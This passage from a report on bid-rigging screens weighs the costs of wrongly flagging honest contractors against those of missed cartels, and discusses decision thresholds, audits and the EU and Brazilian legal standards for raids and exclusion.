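Nobody seems to have published typical legal bills or staff hours for firms that an authority raided and then cleared, but the length of such cases gives some idea of the burden. The European Commission raided cement makers in November 2008 and September 2009, and dropped its case against eight companies in July 2015 for lack of evidence, according to Reuters' *EU scraps probe into Lafarge, Cemex, 6 others* (2015). Seven of the eight had also gone to court over the Commission's demands for information. Ireland's competition authority searched Irish Cement's premises in May 2015 and closed the case in February 2020 for insufficient evidence, according to CCPC's *Closure of investigation into alleged anti-competitive practices in the bagged cement sector* (2020).

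These two examples, which lasted almost seven and almost five years, don't establish an average, and neither is known to have started with a classifier. They also don't show that the companies were honest. KHL's *Cement antitrust case ‘not conclusive’* (2015) reports that the Commission said only that its evidence "was not sufficiently conclusive". The Irish authority reserved the right to reopen its file. An honest firm can therefore spend years under investigation and still be unable to prove its innocence.

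### Share prices after a dawn raid

The best measurements of what a raid costs a company come from event studies. These compare the company's share price around the date of some news with the price predicted from the rest of the market, and attribute the difference to the news. Langus, Motta and Aguzzoni (2010), in *The effect of EU antitrust investigations and fines on a firm's valuation*, found that a surprise inspection by the European Commission lowered the share price by between 1.9% and 4.8% on average. They searched old issues of the *Financial Times* to check that the raids had come as a surprise.

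Other studies found losses of a similar size:

- van den Broek, Kemp and colleagues (2009), in *The Reputational Penalties to Firms in Antitrust Investigations*, examined Dutch listed firms from 1998 to 2008. The first announcement of an investigation lowered their share prices by about 2.3%, a total loss of €4.3 billion.
- *Dawn Raids and Their Effect on the Stock Market* (2023) covers 373 observations of listed firms in cartel cases between 2001 and 2022. It looks at a later moment and finds that a raid lowered share prices by 2.04% in the period before the Commission's decision.

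It is tempting to read these figures as the cost of raiding an honest firm, but Langus and colleagues included only firms that had broken the law. Their model of the investigation also assumes that honest firms are never investigated. In that model, if investors did not expect the raid, the fall in the firm's value is:

fall = p × q × (V_M − V_C + F)

Here p is the chance that the Commission finds an infringement, q is the chance that the courts uphold its decision, and F is the fine. V_M is the firm's value while it goes on breaking the law, and V_C is its value once it has to compete.

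Suppose a company is worth €1 billion with its cartel profits and €960 million without them. The fine would be €20 million, and investors see a 50% chance that the Commission will impose it and the courts uphold it. The company's value then falls by 0.5 × (€40 million + €20 million), or €30 million, which is 3%. Two-thirds of this fall is the expected loss of cartel profits, which an honest company doesn't have. Langus and colleagues also attribute most of the actual losses to the end of the illegal conduct and less than a third to the fine.

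Investors can't tell on the day of the raid whether a company is honest, so an honest company's shares may fall as far as a guilty one's. If the authority later drops the case, the price should recover, apart from legal costs and any lasting damage to the company's reputation. Shareholders who sold in the meantime bear the loss. Langus and colleagues point out that the Commission sometimes closes a case without a public statement, so the recovery may be slow.

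*Industry Impact of Cartels* (Bos, Letterie and Scherl, 2019) comes closer to measuring the effect on honest firms, because it covers companies in the same industries that did not belong to the cartel. The raid and the final decision together had no statistically significant effect on these companies, but the raid alone lowered the value of the European ones. That loss may not have been unfair, since companies outside a cartel can charge more while the cartel keeps prices high, and investors may have expected those profits to end.

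### Contractors that depend on public work

Event studies cover only companies with traded shares, so they leave out most local road builders. A small contractor may also get most of its revenue from a few public buyers, and it can't easily find other customers if they stop accepting its bids. The economic effects of exclusion are fairly well measured, but whether a flag can legally justify exclusion is a separate question.

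*The Employee Costs of Corporate Debarment in Public Procurement* (Szerman, 2022) studies Brazilian firms barred from public contracts between 2014 and 2016 for offences such as fraud or misconduct in tenders. It compares each establishment with similar ones that remained eligible, before and after the ban. Employment fell by 47.7% on average, and the barred establishments were 15.1 percentage points more likely to leave the formal economy. Their workers' annual earnings fell by about 22%, mostly because people lost their jobs. The damage was greater at establishments that depended more on government work.

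All of these firms had been sanctioned, but the results are a better guide than share prices to the cost for honest firms. Szerman attributes the losses mainly to missed government contracts, which a wrongly excluded firm would also miss. An honest firm might lose somewhat less if private customers believed it was innocent.

The effect on reputation is more relevant for a firm that suffers bad publicity but can still bid. To isolate this effect, Szerman followed workers who had left the barred firms before the ban. Their earnings later fell by 12.2% and their chance of having a job by 1.4 percentage points. These estimates are less precise than the main results, and she considers reputation a secondary cause.

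A firm can also lose credit before anyone has established its guilt. *The Real Costs of Washing Away Corruption*, a study of Brazil's Lava Jato investigation, found that investigated firms cut jobs and had less access to loans. Banks with many such borrowers also lent less to firms that were not under investigation, and these firms cut jobs too. Lava Jato was one of the largest anti-corruption operations in the world, whereas a raid on a few road builders would hardly affect the banks. But a small contractor that needs a loan to buy materials could be in trouble within weeks if its bank became reluctant to lend.

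### What authorities lose

The most obvious effect on an authority is lost staff time. In the earlier example of 10,000 tenders, 5% of them rigged, the Swiss ensemble produced 1,387 wrong flags. If an analyst needed half a day to review each one, reviewing them all would take almost 700 working days, or about three years of one person's time. The half-day is a guess, because authorities don't seem to have published how long such reviews take.

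Raids require far more people, and even large authorities have few to spare. The European Commission had the equivalent of 15.6 full-time staff dedicated to inspections in 2023, according to Linklaters' *Evaluating EU antitrust procedures*. But screening can also save time. According to the OECD, authorities use screens to set priorities and to close cases with weak signs of illegal conduct.

The greater loss may come from a real cartel that goes undetected while investigators pursue a wrong flag. In Ticino, cartel members won public contracts worth 248 million francs in 75 months. At an overcharge of 45%, about 77 million of this was overpayment, or roughly a million francs a month. If a wrong flag delayed the discovery of such a cartel by a year, taxpayers would lose about 12 million francs. This loss would arise only if the authority had more promising cases than its staff could investigate.

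Wrong flags may also make judges more sceptical. In countries where an authority needs a warrant for a raid, a judge who has approved several fruitless searches might demand stronger evidence the next time, even if the cartel is real. No study seems to have measured this.

### Honest firms that change how they bid

A buyer that receives a flag before awarding the contract may postpone or cancel the tender. If the contract is for road repairs, the road then stays in poor condition for longer, and the firms have to prepare new bids. Cancelling can also make collusion easier. In Ticino, every bidder could see the summary of the bids. Under a rule like that, each firm would enter a second round knowing what its rivals had bid in the first.

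Classifiers can raise prices without flagging anyone if honest firms avoid conduct that might look suspicious. Some may stop bidding in markets where they expect to be flagged. Suppose four firms could do a job, and each one's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between €1 million and €1.3 million. In standard auction theory, the average winning price equals the average second-lowest cost, which is €1.12 million. If one firm stays away, the average price rises by €30,000 to €1.15 million, even though the remaining three still compete.

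Other firms may avoid lawful joint bids. Joint bids let small contractors take on projects that none of them could manage alone, but they also give rivals a reason to talk, and *Public procurement cartels* uses them as one of its indicators. In Ticino they were a poor sign of collusion, making up 17% of bids in the cartel period (180 of 1,060) and 18% after the cartel ended (42 of 229). Discouraging joint bids there would have affected honest firms as much as colluding ones.

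Firms could also avoid bidding close to their rivals. A single firm can't control the spread of bids in a tender, but if it expects rivals to bid near a published cost estimate, it can keep its own bid away from that figure. If it bids higher, it either loses a contract it could have won or charges the public more.

Nobody seems to have measured any of these effects, which would be difficult because bids that firms decide not to make leave no record. Researchers could compare the number of bidders before and after an authority announces a screening program, in markets it screens and in similar ones it doesn't. But the announcement would also scare off cartel members who had been submitting cover bids, so a fall in the number of bidders wouldn't necessarily mean less competition.

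### What a missed cartel costs

The cost of missed cartels is much better documented. Imhof and colleagues (2026) report that estimates of the overcharge from bid rigging commonly fall between 15% and 30%. They also cite Connor's 2014 meta-analysis of 1,517 estimates for cartels of all kinds. The median overcharge was 23.3%, but the mean was 50.4% because a few cartels raised prices enormously. These figures, too, come only from discovered cartels.

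An overcharge is a percentage of the competitive price, not of the price the buyer pays. With a 20% overcharge, a contract that should cost €1 million costs €1.2 million, and the buyer loses one-sixth of what it spends. Firms outside the cartel may add to the loss by raising their own prices. Caoui (2022) attributed at least 35% of the total harm from the Texas school milk cartel to this effect.

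For the Ticino cartel, Imhof and colleagues estimated an overcharge of at least 45%. They compared bids from 183 rigged tenders with bids from 40 tenders in the 13 months after the cartel collapsed, adjusting for inflation. Their main method, double machine learning, has three steps:

1. Random forests predict each bid from the firm's distance to the site, its backlog of work, its closest and least busy rivals, the season and other factors.
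2. Other random forests use the same information to predict how likely the bid was to come from the cartel period.
3. The method adjusts for both predictions and estimates the remaining difference between cartel and competitive prices.

As in cross-validation, the forests never predict a bid that they were trained on.

Taxpayers usually pay the lowest bid. The main method estimated the overcharge on these bids at 56% to 92%, depending on the years included, and the 56% estimate has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 21% to 102%. A simpler regression that allowed for a trend in prices gave 56% for the lowest bids and 45% for all bids. The "at least 45%" figure is therefore the smallest of several estimates, not a true lower limit.

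To check the method, Imhof and colleagues pretended that the cartel had started in 2002 and compared the years before and after. Since the firms colluded throughout, the correct estimate was zero. The estimate for the lowest bids was 7%, which was not statistically significant. But this isn't very reassuring, because with so few tenders, even a spurious effect of 40% would not have been statistically significant.

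A more serious problem is contract size. The average contract was worth 1.36 million francs in the cartel period and 0.85 million afterwards. Some of this fall came from lower prices, but the jobs may also have been smaller. The method uses total bids, and the controls Imhof and colleagues list do not include job size, so it could count smaller jobs as lower prices.

The engineers' estimates provide a check that does account for size, because they refer to the same jobs as the bids. Under the cartel, the lowest bids were close to or above the estimates, and they then fell by the 30 points described earlier. If the estimates stayed at cartel levels, a job that had cost 100 now cost 70. That implies an overcharge of 43%, which supports a figure near the bottom of the range. Both calculations use prices from the year after the collapse, so they would exaggerate the overcharge if firms were then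 bidding below cost to win customers from each other.

### Which error is worse?

In *The Limits of Antitrust* (1984), Frank Easterbrook, a law professor who later became a US federal judge, argued that wrongly condemning harmless conduct does more lasting damage than missing an offence. He reasoned that a ruling against a useful business practice binds later cases, so every firm loses that practice. If a court instead lets a monopolist go, the monopolist's high prices attract competitors, who eventually bring prices down.

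The first half of this argument doesn't apply well to wrong flags. Easterbrook worried about legal rules that prohibit useful conduct, but hardly anyone thinks secret agreements to rig tenders are useful. A wrong flag is a mistake about whether such an agreement exists, and it doesn't bind anyone in later cases.

But a classifier can have an effect similar to a bad precedent. If it wrongly treats joint bids or narrow spreads as suspicious, it will repeat the error in every tender until somebody retrains it, and honest firms may change how they bid in the meantime. Easterbrook's concern therefore applies more strongly to systematic errors that firms can anticipate than to random ones.

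The claim that markets correct missed offences fails in a market like Ticino's. High prices attracted no effective competition because outsiders couldn't get asphalt. Asphalt has to be laid within about an hour and a half, before it cools, so a road builder needs a plant within 50–80 km. Cartel members controlled 60–80% of the local supply, and their written agreement prohibited them from selling to anyone else. The threat of losing their own supply also kept members from breaking the agreement.

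The public buyer didn't bring prices down either. It needed the roads, so it had little choice but to pay, and its engineers had come to see the cartel's prices as normal.

Ticino was an extreme case, and a cartel that can't keep outsiders away should be less stable. But even cartels that fall apart can last a long time. The 70 Spanish cartels mentioned earlier had lasted 9.4 years on average.

The answer also depends on what counts as a cost. An overcharge mostly moves money from taxpayers to firms, while legal work and pointless investigations use up labour. The Ticino cartel charged the public far too much but wasted little in production, because it usually gave each job to a firm with low costs. Someone who counts only wasted resources would therefore consider a missed cartel less harmful than a finance ministry would, although the higher taxes needed to pay for the overcharge also cause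 economic losses.

Petit argues in *A Theory of Antitrust Limits* that the costs of monopoly and of judicial errors should be compared empirically in each setting, without assuming either that markets work well or that courts work badly. For bid rigging, the evidence is currently one-sided, with more than a thousand estimates of cartel overcharges but apparently none of the cost of raiding an honest contractor.

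## How should an authority choose its threshold and its next step?

An authority should act on a flag when the expected benefit of stopping a cartel exceeds the expected loss from acting against an honest firm. That loss is much smaller for a desk review than for a dawn raid, so a desk review is worth doing on far weaker evidence, and the two steps need different thresholds.

### A threshold for each step

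Let p be the probability that the flagged firms colluded. C is the cost of acting against an honest firm, including the firm's own costs, and B is the net benefit of acting against a real cartel. Acting beats doing nothing if

p × B > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as

p > C / (C + B)

Huber and Imhof don't assign a cost to either error and let each authority decide how to weigh them. The next table applies the formula to invented costs in euros. The last column shows each probability as a suspicion score, using the rescaling described earlier for a market with 5% prevalence and a classifier trained on Huber and Imhof's data.

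| Step | C | B | Act if the probability exceeds | Score needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desk review | 2,000 | 150,000 | 1.3% | 0.21 |
| Dawn raid over one rigged tender | 500,000 | 150,000 | 77% | 0.99 |
| Dawn raid that ends a cartel before it rigs 40 such tenders | 500,000 | 6,000,000 | 8% | 0.62 |

The two raids cost the same, but the threshold for raiding falls from 77% to 8% because ending a cartel saves the overcharge on all the tenders it would have rigged. The decision therefore depends heavily on how long the cartel would have lasted, which a classifier doesn't estimate.

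The cost to honest firms matters too. If €450,000 of the €500,000 falls on the firms, an authority that counted only its own €50,000 would raid at any probability above 0.8%. This mistake is easy to make because the firms' share never appears in the authority's budget.

The formula compares acting with doing nothing, but an authority can usually make a cheaper check first. If it raided 100 markets, each with an 8% chance of containing the cartel in the last row, it would stop eight cartels on average. That would gain €48 million, but the raids on the 92 honest markets would cost €46 million. If a €2,000 review of each market first cleared 80% of the honest ones and mistakenly cleared 10% of the cartels, about 26 markets would be left to raid. Those raids would gain about €43 million and cost about €9 million, so the net gain would rise from €2 million to about €34 million.

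For the desk review, 1.3% is probably too low, because a review alone doesn't end a cartel. If only one in ten reviews of rigged tenders eventually leads to the end of a cartel, B is roughly €15,000 and the threshold rises to about 12%, which corresponds to a score of 0.73.

When an authority picks a threshold, it makes an implicit judgement about C and B, even if it has never estimated them. At 5% prevalence, raising the ensemble's threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 removes 437 wrong flags and 64 correct ones per 10,000 tenders. This change is an improvement only if a correct flag is worth less than about seven times the cost of a wrong one.

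Wallimann and Sticher's tool for the Swiss railways has two thresholds. It labels a tender "suspicious" if the score is between 0.5 and 0.7 and "very suspicious" if the score is higher. Their decision tree for purchasing managers has a fixed threshold of 0.5, so managers can't adjust it to the cost of the next step, which is handing suspicious tenders to a superior for further checks.

### Counting flags across a market

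One flag rarely justifies more than a review, but several can justify much more if their errors are independent. At 5% prevalence, a flag from the ensemble raises the probability of collusion to 23%. A second flag with the same error rates, based on independent evidence, would raise it to 63%, and a third to 91%.

Huber and Imhof's rule of investigating markets with more than 50% of tenders flagged, and analysing those with 20–50% further, relies on this effect. Suppose that every honest tender has an independent 15% chance of a flag. The probability of exactly k flags among n honest tenders is then

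n! / (k! × (n − k)!) × 0.15^k × 0.85^(n − k)

In an honest market of 20 tenders, the chance of 11 or more flags is about 4 in 100,000. The chance of at least four flags (20% of the tenders) is 35%. An authority using the rule would almost never open an investigation into honest markets of this size, but it would send more than a third of them for further analysis.

Small honest markets are more likely to reach the 20% limit because the share of flagged tenders varies more by chance when there are fewer tenders. With 100 honest tenders instead of 20, the probability of reaching it is only 11%. To analyse fewer than 5% of honest markets, an authority could require seven flags out of 20 tenders, or 22 out of 100.

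The 50% limit protects honest firms well under these assumptions, but it lets many cartels avoid an immediate investigation. With 15% false positives and 17% false negatives, the classifier flags more than half of the tenders on average only if at least 52% of them are rigged. If a cartel rigged a third of the tenders in a market, the classifier would flag about 38% of all tenders there. The rule is therefore better at detecting cartels like Ticino's, which controlled nearly all tenders, than cartels that rig one type of contract.

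All of these probabilities hold only if errors are independent, but a price floor or a shared asphalt plant affects many tenders at once. Suppose that one honest market in ten has such a feature, and that the classifier wrongly flags 60% of tenders there and 10% elsewhere. The average error rate is still 15%, but the chance that an honest market of 20 tenders exceeds the 50% limit rises to 7.6%, almost 2,000 times the earlier figure. A rate of 60% is plausible, since the graph attention network wrongly flagged 61% of the competitive tenders in one small Swiss market.

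More data makes this worse. With 100 tenders per market, the chance of exceeding the 50% limit rises from 7.6% to 9.7%, because the affected markets then exceed it almost every time. A second classifier that uses the same bids doesn't help much either, since whatever misled the first will probably mislead the second.

### What to check after a flag

Follow-up checks are most useful when a cartel and an innocent cause would give different results. Huber and Imhof recommend looking for a stable group of firms, a geographical cluster and a pattern of rotation.

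A cartel needs regular contact between its members, so the flags it causes should be concentrated in tenders where the same firms bid. The best comparison is with other tenders in the same market. If the classifier flags 12 of 20 tenders in which three particular firms all bid, and only 3 of 20 in which they didn't, a price floor can't explain the difference, because it would have affected both sets.

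A geographical cluster is weaker evidence. It makes random error a less likely explanation, but firms that buy from the same asphalt plant are also close together. An investigator who finds a cluster still has to check what else the firms have in common.

Rotation is also ambiguous, because honest firms may take turns winning. *Using Bid Rotation and Incumbency to Detect Collusion* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by comparing narrow winners with narrow losers, as described earlier. The same comparison works when one firm keeps winning the same customer's contracts. But it needs many near-ties, and a cartel produces few if it keeps its cover bids well above the winning bid.

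An authority that lacks the amounts of losing bids can still check which firms lose to which. *Recurrent losers* (Villamil and Kertész, 2026) does this for 200,065 contracts from district offices of the Philippine public works department. The test covers every pair of bidders that met at least three times in a market, defined as one office over three years. It calculates how often one firm would win against the other if all the bidders in each tender had the same chance of winning.

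Suppose firm B won four of the five tenders it entered together with firm A, and each tender had four bidders. If all bidders had equal chances, B would win four or more only 1.6% of the time. Villamil and Kertész corrected for the large number of pairs, aiming for a false discovery rate of 5%, and kept only pairs with at least three such wins. They found 8,728 suspicious relationships in 407 of the 564 markets.

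That 5% limits only the errors that arise by chance when all bidders are equally likely to win, so it doesn't mean that 95% of the relationships are collusive. A firm that is simply cheaper than its rival will also win repeatedly, and the test will report the pair. Villamil and Kertész acknowledge this and use the results to rank offices by the share of contested tenders that involve a reported pair. Two of the three offices that officials had referred for bid rigging were among the 12 highest in 2023–2025. This is encouraging, but three cases are too few to measure error rates.

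The order of the checks also matters. Asking the firms for an explanation may be the quickest way to clear honest ones, but it warns guilty ones. Huber and Imhof point out that a cartel might destroy evidence if it learned of the screening. It might also change its bids. Kawai and Nakabayashi found that firms' bids passed a test for bid rigging after an intervention, but the evidence suggested that the firms were still colluding and had learned to hide it. An authority should therefore first use what it can get without alerting anyone, such as official bid records and the buyer's pricing rules. Even for a seemingly inexpensive step such as a warning letter, B can be negative if the only effect is that a cartel learns to conceal itself.

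### Ranking cases and auditing the rest

If more flags exceed the threshold than staff can review, the authority has to rank them. Ranking by suspicion score alone leaves out the size of the possible overcharge. Suppose one group of firms has a 40% chance of being a cartel that overcharges the public by €30,000 a year, and another has a 10% chance of being one that overcharges by €750,000. The expected overcharge is €12,000 a year for the first group and €75,000 for the second, so the second should be reviewed first even though it is probably not a cartel.

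Ranking flags by expected savings makes good use of a small staff, but the results of those reviews are a poor guide to the classifier's error rates because the cases aren't representative. To measure precision, an authority should also review some flags picked at random. To measure the false negative rate, it has to audit a random sample of tenders that the classifier did not flag.

In the earlier example of 10,000 tenders with 5% prevalence, the ensemble leaves 8,199 tenders unflagged, including 86 rigged ones. Suppose analysts audit 300 of these 8,199 at random and find three rigged. This suggests that the ensemble missed about 82 rigged tenders in total. With 414 rigged tenders among the flagged ones, the false negative rate would be about 17%. But because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the share of unflagged tenders that are rigged runs from 0.2% to 2.9%, so the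 false negative rate could be between 4% and 36%.

Auditing more tenders just below the threshold would narrow the range, because missed cartels are more likely there. The analysts would then have to give these tenders less weight in the calculation to correct for the oversampling. They should also not know which tenders the classifier flagged, because they might look harder at those.

The audit can also be wrong, in either direction. An auditor who mistook 1% of honest tenders for rigged ones would find about three false cases in the sample of 300, which would double the estimate. An auditor who couldn't find proof against a careful cartel would make the classifier look better than it is. Even so, random audits would give authorities labelled cases from markets that nobody had suspected, which they now lack. None of the authorities discussed earlier seems to have published the results of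 such an audit.

### Tests designed to spare honest firms

Some tests limit false positives by design and need no labelled cases. *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions* (Chassang, Kawai and colleagues, 2022) presents tests that a competitive firm should pass whatever it knows about its rivals. They check whether a firm could have earned more by changing only its own bids. If it could, and it had many chances to notice, competition doesn't explain its bids.

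The auctions in Tsuchiura show why it helps to check both. Bidders there won 22.6% of the time. If a firm had bid 2% less while its rivals' bids stayed the same, it would have won 66.2% of the time. Consider a firm that bids 100:

- If its costs are 90, bidding 98 would raise its expected profit from 2.3 to 5.3.
- If its costs are 97.5, cutting the bid would lower its expected profit. But it could have bid 0.08% more and won almost as often, which would have raised its profit by about 3%.

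At either cost, the firm would have gained by changing its bid. Chassang and colleagues calculate that at most 40% of the bidding decisions in Tsuchiura were competitive, assuming firms bid at least 2.5% above their costs. The test has a 95% confidence level, so a firm that always competes should fail it no more than 5% of the time.

This protection lowers the tests' power, so they miss more collusion. Chassang and colleagues applied them to the 30 most active bidders in each of two Japanese datasets. Eighteen of the 30 failed in the municipal auctions, and 24 failed in the national ones. If all 30 had been honest, one or two failures would have been expected in each dataset. But the conclusions about each firm are cautious. Even the worst result for a municipal firm is consistent with up to 86% of its bids being competitive.

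The tests also need a lot of data on each firm. The most active municipal bidder entered 347 auctions, while the average one entered 23. In the simplest version of the guarantee, a win rate estimated from 347 auctions can be off by 15 percentage points, and one estimated from 23 auctions by 57. Even with the more precise approximation that Chassang and colleagues use, a small contractor will rarely have bid often enough to fail the tests.

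The guarantee also depends on its assumptions. The 2.5% minimum markup is debatable, since Chassang and colleagues cite estimates as low as 0.1% for highway contracts in Michigan. An honest firm could fail the test if it bids very close to cost or consistently misjudges its rivals. Failing is strong evidence of something other than ordinary competition, but it doesn't prove a secret agreement, and the test can't distinguish one from tacit collusion.

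### How wrong flags can help a cartel

False positives can harm honest firms and can also give a cartel a way to punish members who break the agreement. *Screening Adaptive Cartels* (Ortner, Chassang and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a theoretical model, not with evidence from an actual cartel. In the paper's example, the authority flags every firm in a market if the winning price suddenly jumps or falls, a common sign that a cartel has formed or collapsed.

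In a simplified version with invented figures, four firms share contracts that each bring a profit of €100,000 at the cartel price, so each firm earns €25,000 per tender on average. The firms value each future tender at 70% of the one before. Staying in the cartel is worth 25,000 / (1 − 0.7), or about €83,000. Undercutting the others brings almost €100,000 at once and nothing afterwards, because the others respond by bidding at cost. Every firm would cheat, so the cartel couldn't survive.

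Once the authority introduces its test, a firm that cheats on the cartel makes the price collapse, and the authority flags every firm. If a flag costs a firm €30,000 in today's money, cheating is worth only €70,000, which is less than the €83,000 from staying in, so the test has made the cartel stable. The authority would flag even a firm that undercut the others in the first tender and competed in every later one, although that firm had never gone along with the cartel.

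Cartels could exploit other tests in a similar way. Bajari and Ye's test checks whether firms respond to their costs in the same way. Two cartel members could bid so that one raises its price with distance from the site and the other lowers it. A third firm would then differ from at least one of them however it bid, and so would fail the test. Ortner and colleagues think that screens based on the coefficient of variation or the winning margin are also unlikely to protect honest firms, because these screens apply to the whole tender and a firm can't control its rivals' bids. Ortner and colleagues don't analyse trained classifiers, but a classifier that uses the same screens presumably has the same weakness.

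Ortner and colleagues propose safe tests, which a competitive firm will almost certainly pass once there are enough data, even if its rivals collude. A member that leaves the cartel can protect itself by competing, so the others can't use the authority as a threat. They prove that safe tests don't significantly expand what a cartel can enforce. The tests by Chassang and colleagues are safe in this sense.

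An authority can use a safe test and a classifier together. If it acts only against firms that fail both, the combination is also safe. Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 firms, of which 230 colluded, and 40% of the colluding firms and 5% of the honest ones fail a safe test. About 92 colluding and 39 honest firms would remain, so precision would rise from 23% to 70%, but 138 colluding firms would escape. The higher precision would not justify missing those firms in a desk review, but it could when choosing which firms to raid.

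### Auctions that use the classifier's output

A buyer could also use a classifier in the auction itself, without waiting for an investigation. Kudva, Dowling and Aswani (2025) propose this in *Collusion-Resistant Auction Design using Side Information* for a seller with several identical items. The seller sets a single price from the bids of firms that the classifier considers honest and serves those firms first. Any items left over go to the suspected colluders at the same price. Kudva and colleagues conclude that false positives do more harm than false negatives in this design, so they prefer a classifier that misses some colluders to one that flags honest bidders.

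The design was tested on simulated bidders and would need changes for procurement, where a buyer usually awards one contract to the lowest bid. It would also remove the stages at which somebody might notice a mistake, so an honest firm flagged by mistake would lose its place in the queue before any analyst had looked at its bids.

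## How much legal weight can a flag carry?

A flag is enough to open a file and, with other evidence, can help justify a dawn raid, but it falls far short of proving that a firm colluded. According to the OECD, an authority usually needs less evidence to open an investigation or raid a firm than to issue a final decision, because for a final decision it must prove the facts and may have to convince a court.

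The table gives the test for each step in the EU and in another legal system. "Indications" are facts that suggest an infringement without proving it.

| Step | Test in the EU | Test elsewhere | Is one flag enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a file | the authority's own judgement | much the same in the UK | yes |
| Demanding information | a stated purpose, and only necessary questions | UK: reasonable grounds to suspect an infringement | possibly |
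| Dawn raid | sufficiently serious indications | Brazil: a judge's warrant | hardly ever |
| Excluding a bidder | sufficiently plausible indications of collusion | UK: the buyer considers that the firm broke competition law | no |
| Finding an infringement | precise and consistent evidence | Brazil: no other plausible explanation | no |
| Criminal conviction | left to national courts | proof beyond reasonable doubt, or similar | no |

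The last column is a judgement based on how often flags are wrong, because courts have rarely dealt with trained classifiers. With the Swiss ensemble's error rates and a prevalence of 5%, a flag has a 23% chance of being right. None of the legal tests is defined as a percentage, but a 23% chance could be a reasonable ground for suspicion, though not proof.

### Opening a file and demanding information

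An authority needs hardly any justification to open a file, since reading old bids imposes nothing on the bidders. The OECD still advises analysing the results carefully first, to avoid pursuing cases with little chance of success.

Demanding information is different because firms must answer. Under Regulation 1/2003, which governs EU competition investigations, the European Commission must say why it wants the information and may ask only for what it needs. In 2016 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, annulled the Commission's demands to HeidelbergCement and other cement makers because the Commission had described its suspicions too vaguely. The ruling came months after the Commission dropped the cement case described earlier.

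A letter that said only "our classifier flagged your tenders" would probably be too vague as well. It would have to specify the contracts, years and kind of agreement the authority suspects, none of which is part of a suspicion score.

In the UK, the CMA needs reasonable grounds to suspect an infringement before it can compel answers. A suspicion can be reasonable even if it is probably wrong, but whether a flag provides reasonable grounds depends on how the classifier performs in the market concerned. In the Ohio school milk market, the graph attention network flagged competitive tenders more often than rigged ones, so a flag there would provide no grounds for suspicion.

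### A raid that began with a text search

The most informative recent ruling on a raid based on screening concerns tyre pricing rather than public tenders. The Commission suspected tyre makers of using earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors, to signal future prices to each other. According to Slaughter and May's *Competition and Regulatory Newsletter*, the Commission obtained transcripts of hundreds of thousands of calls from many industries and searched them for pairs of words, 100 about strategic decisions and 400 about what competitors were doing or would do.

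The tyre industry stood out. Officials then read the main manufacturers' calls themselves, including calls the search had not picked out, and found phrases such as "we want to send a signal". In January 2024 the Commission raided Michelin and several other companies. Noerr's *AI-assisted analysis of companies' public communications triggers EU Commission's antitrust dawn raids* describes the search as AI-assisted, although searching for listed word pairs is much simpler than training a classifier.

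Michelin asked the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, to annul the decision that ordered the raid. It argued that such phrases were normal in the industry and that its executives had been answering analysts' questions. In July 2025 the court ruled that even if this were true, the Commission's reading was plausible and the Commission was entitled to check it. The Commission can therefore order a raid despite an innocent explanation that might later defeat a charge.

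But the court annulled the decision for the period before 16 January 2019. The Commission had also searched calls from those years and found nothing suspicious, and the court didn't let it rely on later calls instead. The Commission needs sufficiently serious and specific indications for each period it wants to investigate, according to Mondaq's *Fishing Expedition Or Legitimate Dawn Raid*. Without them, a raid violates the firm's right to respect for its premises under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Commission can't use any seized evidence that relates to the earlier years (European Rubber Journal, *Michelin wins partial EU court victory in anti-trust case*, 2025). Michelin decided not to take the case further (Crofts, *Michelin declines further EU court fight over tire-cartel raids*, 2025).

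Clifford Chance (2025) contrasts the partial annulment with the Symrise case, in which the same court upheld the Commission's decision in full. So the annulment doesn't mean that EU judges have become generally hostile to raids.

The reasoning about periods would matter for bid data. If an authority screened a group's tenders from 2016 to 2024 and got flags only from 2021 onwards, it would struggle to justify searching for documents from 2016. That limit is sensible if the classifier suits the market, because a classifier that catches 83% of rigged tenders would be very unlikely to miss every tender in a long rigged series. If the classifier doesn't suit the market, perhaps because outsiders bid in the earlier years, a lack of flags is weak evidence that the firms did not collude.

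The Michelin case also relied heavily on human reading. A low coefficient of variation is harder to interpret than a remark about sending a signal, so an authority relying on a classifier would need to look beyond the flags for more specific evidence, such as a stable group of firms taking turns to win.

### A shared email address in Brazil

In Brazil, a judge must approve a raid in advance, and judges usually do so only after a cartel member has applied for leniency. In a case about fire-protection services, the competition authority CADE got a warrant based on its screening results, without a leniency application.

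The case began with a complaint rather than a screen. In 2015, according to CADE, an employee in its own procurement unit complained about signs of wrongdoing in an online auction for fire brigades. The OECD adds that two bidders had given the same contact email address and that one person worked for both and had links to other firms in the market.

CADE then widened the search. It screened the tenders in which the linked firms had bid, listed their competitors in those tenders, and screened every tender in which those competitors had bid. It looked at the average bid, the spread of bids and how often each firm was an outlier, and checked the bids' digits against Benford's law. It also used an "entropy" test to look for firms that always won or always lost, and a cluster analysis to identify firms that often bid in the same tenders, so that it could compare the screens between groups.

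In October 2018, police searched 13 companies by CADE's count and 14 by the OECD's. They found signs that the firms had communicated, and the OECD reports that the firms had exchanged competitively sensitive information. In September 2021, CADE opened formal proceedings against 42 companies and 43 individuals. CADE's tribunal had not ruled by October 2022, when the OECD described the case, and no final decision seems to be public.

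The raids supported the suspicion of collusion, but for far fewer tenders than the screens had suggested. Before the raids, CADE believed a group of companies had coordinated in at least 4,700 tenders. Afterwards it reported collusion in just over 50, about 1% of that number. The other 99% aren't necessarily false positives, because the police can't have found messages about every tender. But if a fine or a damages claim depended on the number of rigged tenders, the figure a court accepted would matter a great deal.

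The judge also had evidence of a shared address and a shared employee, so the case is not an example of a warrant based on a flag alone. The method of widening the search also has a weakness, because an honest firm enters the data just by bidding against a suspect.

### Excluding a bidder without a prior decision

A flag could do the most harm with the least proof when a public buyer uses it to exclude a firm. Article 57(4)(d) of Directive 2014/24, the EU's main procurement law, lets a buyer exclude a firm if it has "sufficiently plausible indications" that the firm agreed with others to distort competition. No authority or court has to establish the agreement first. The exclusion can last up to three years from the relevant event, and member states can require buyers to exclude such firms.

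The Court of Justice has confirmed that this power belongs to buyers. In *Infraestruturas de Portugal* (C-66/22), decided in December 2023, it held that a member state can't give its competition authority the sole right to decide on exclusion. It also held that national law can't limit exclusion to the tender in which the collusion took place. A suspicion about one road contract can therefore affect a firm's bids for later ones, but the buyer has to give reasons for its decision.

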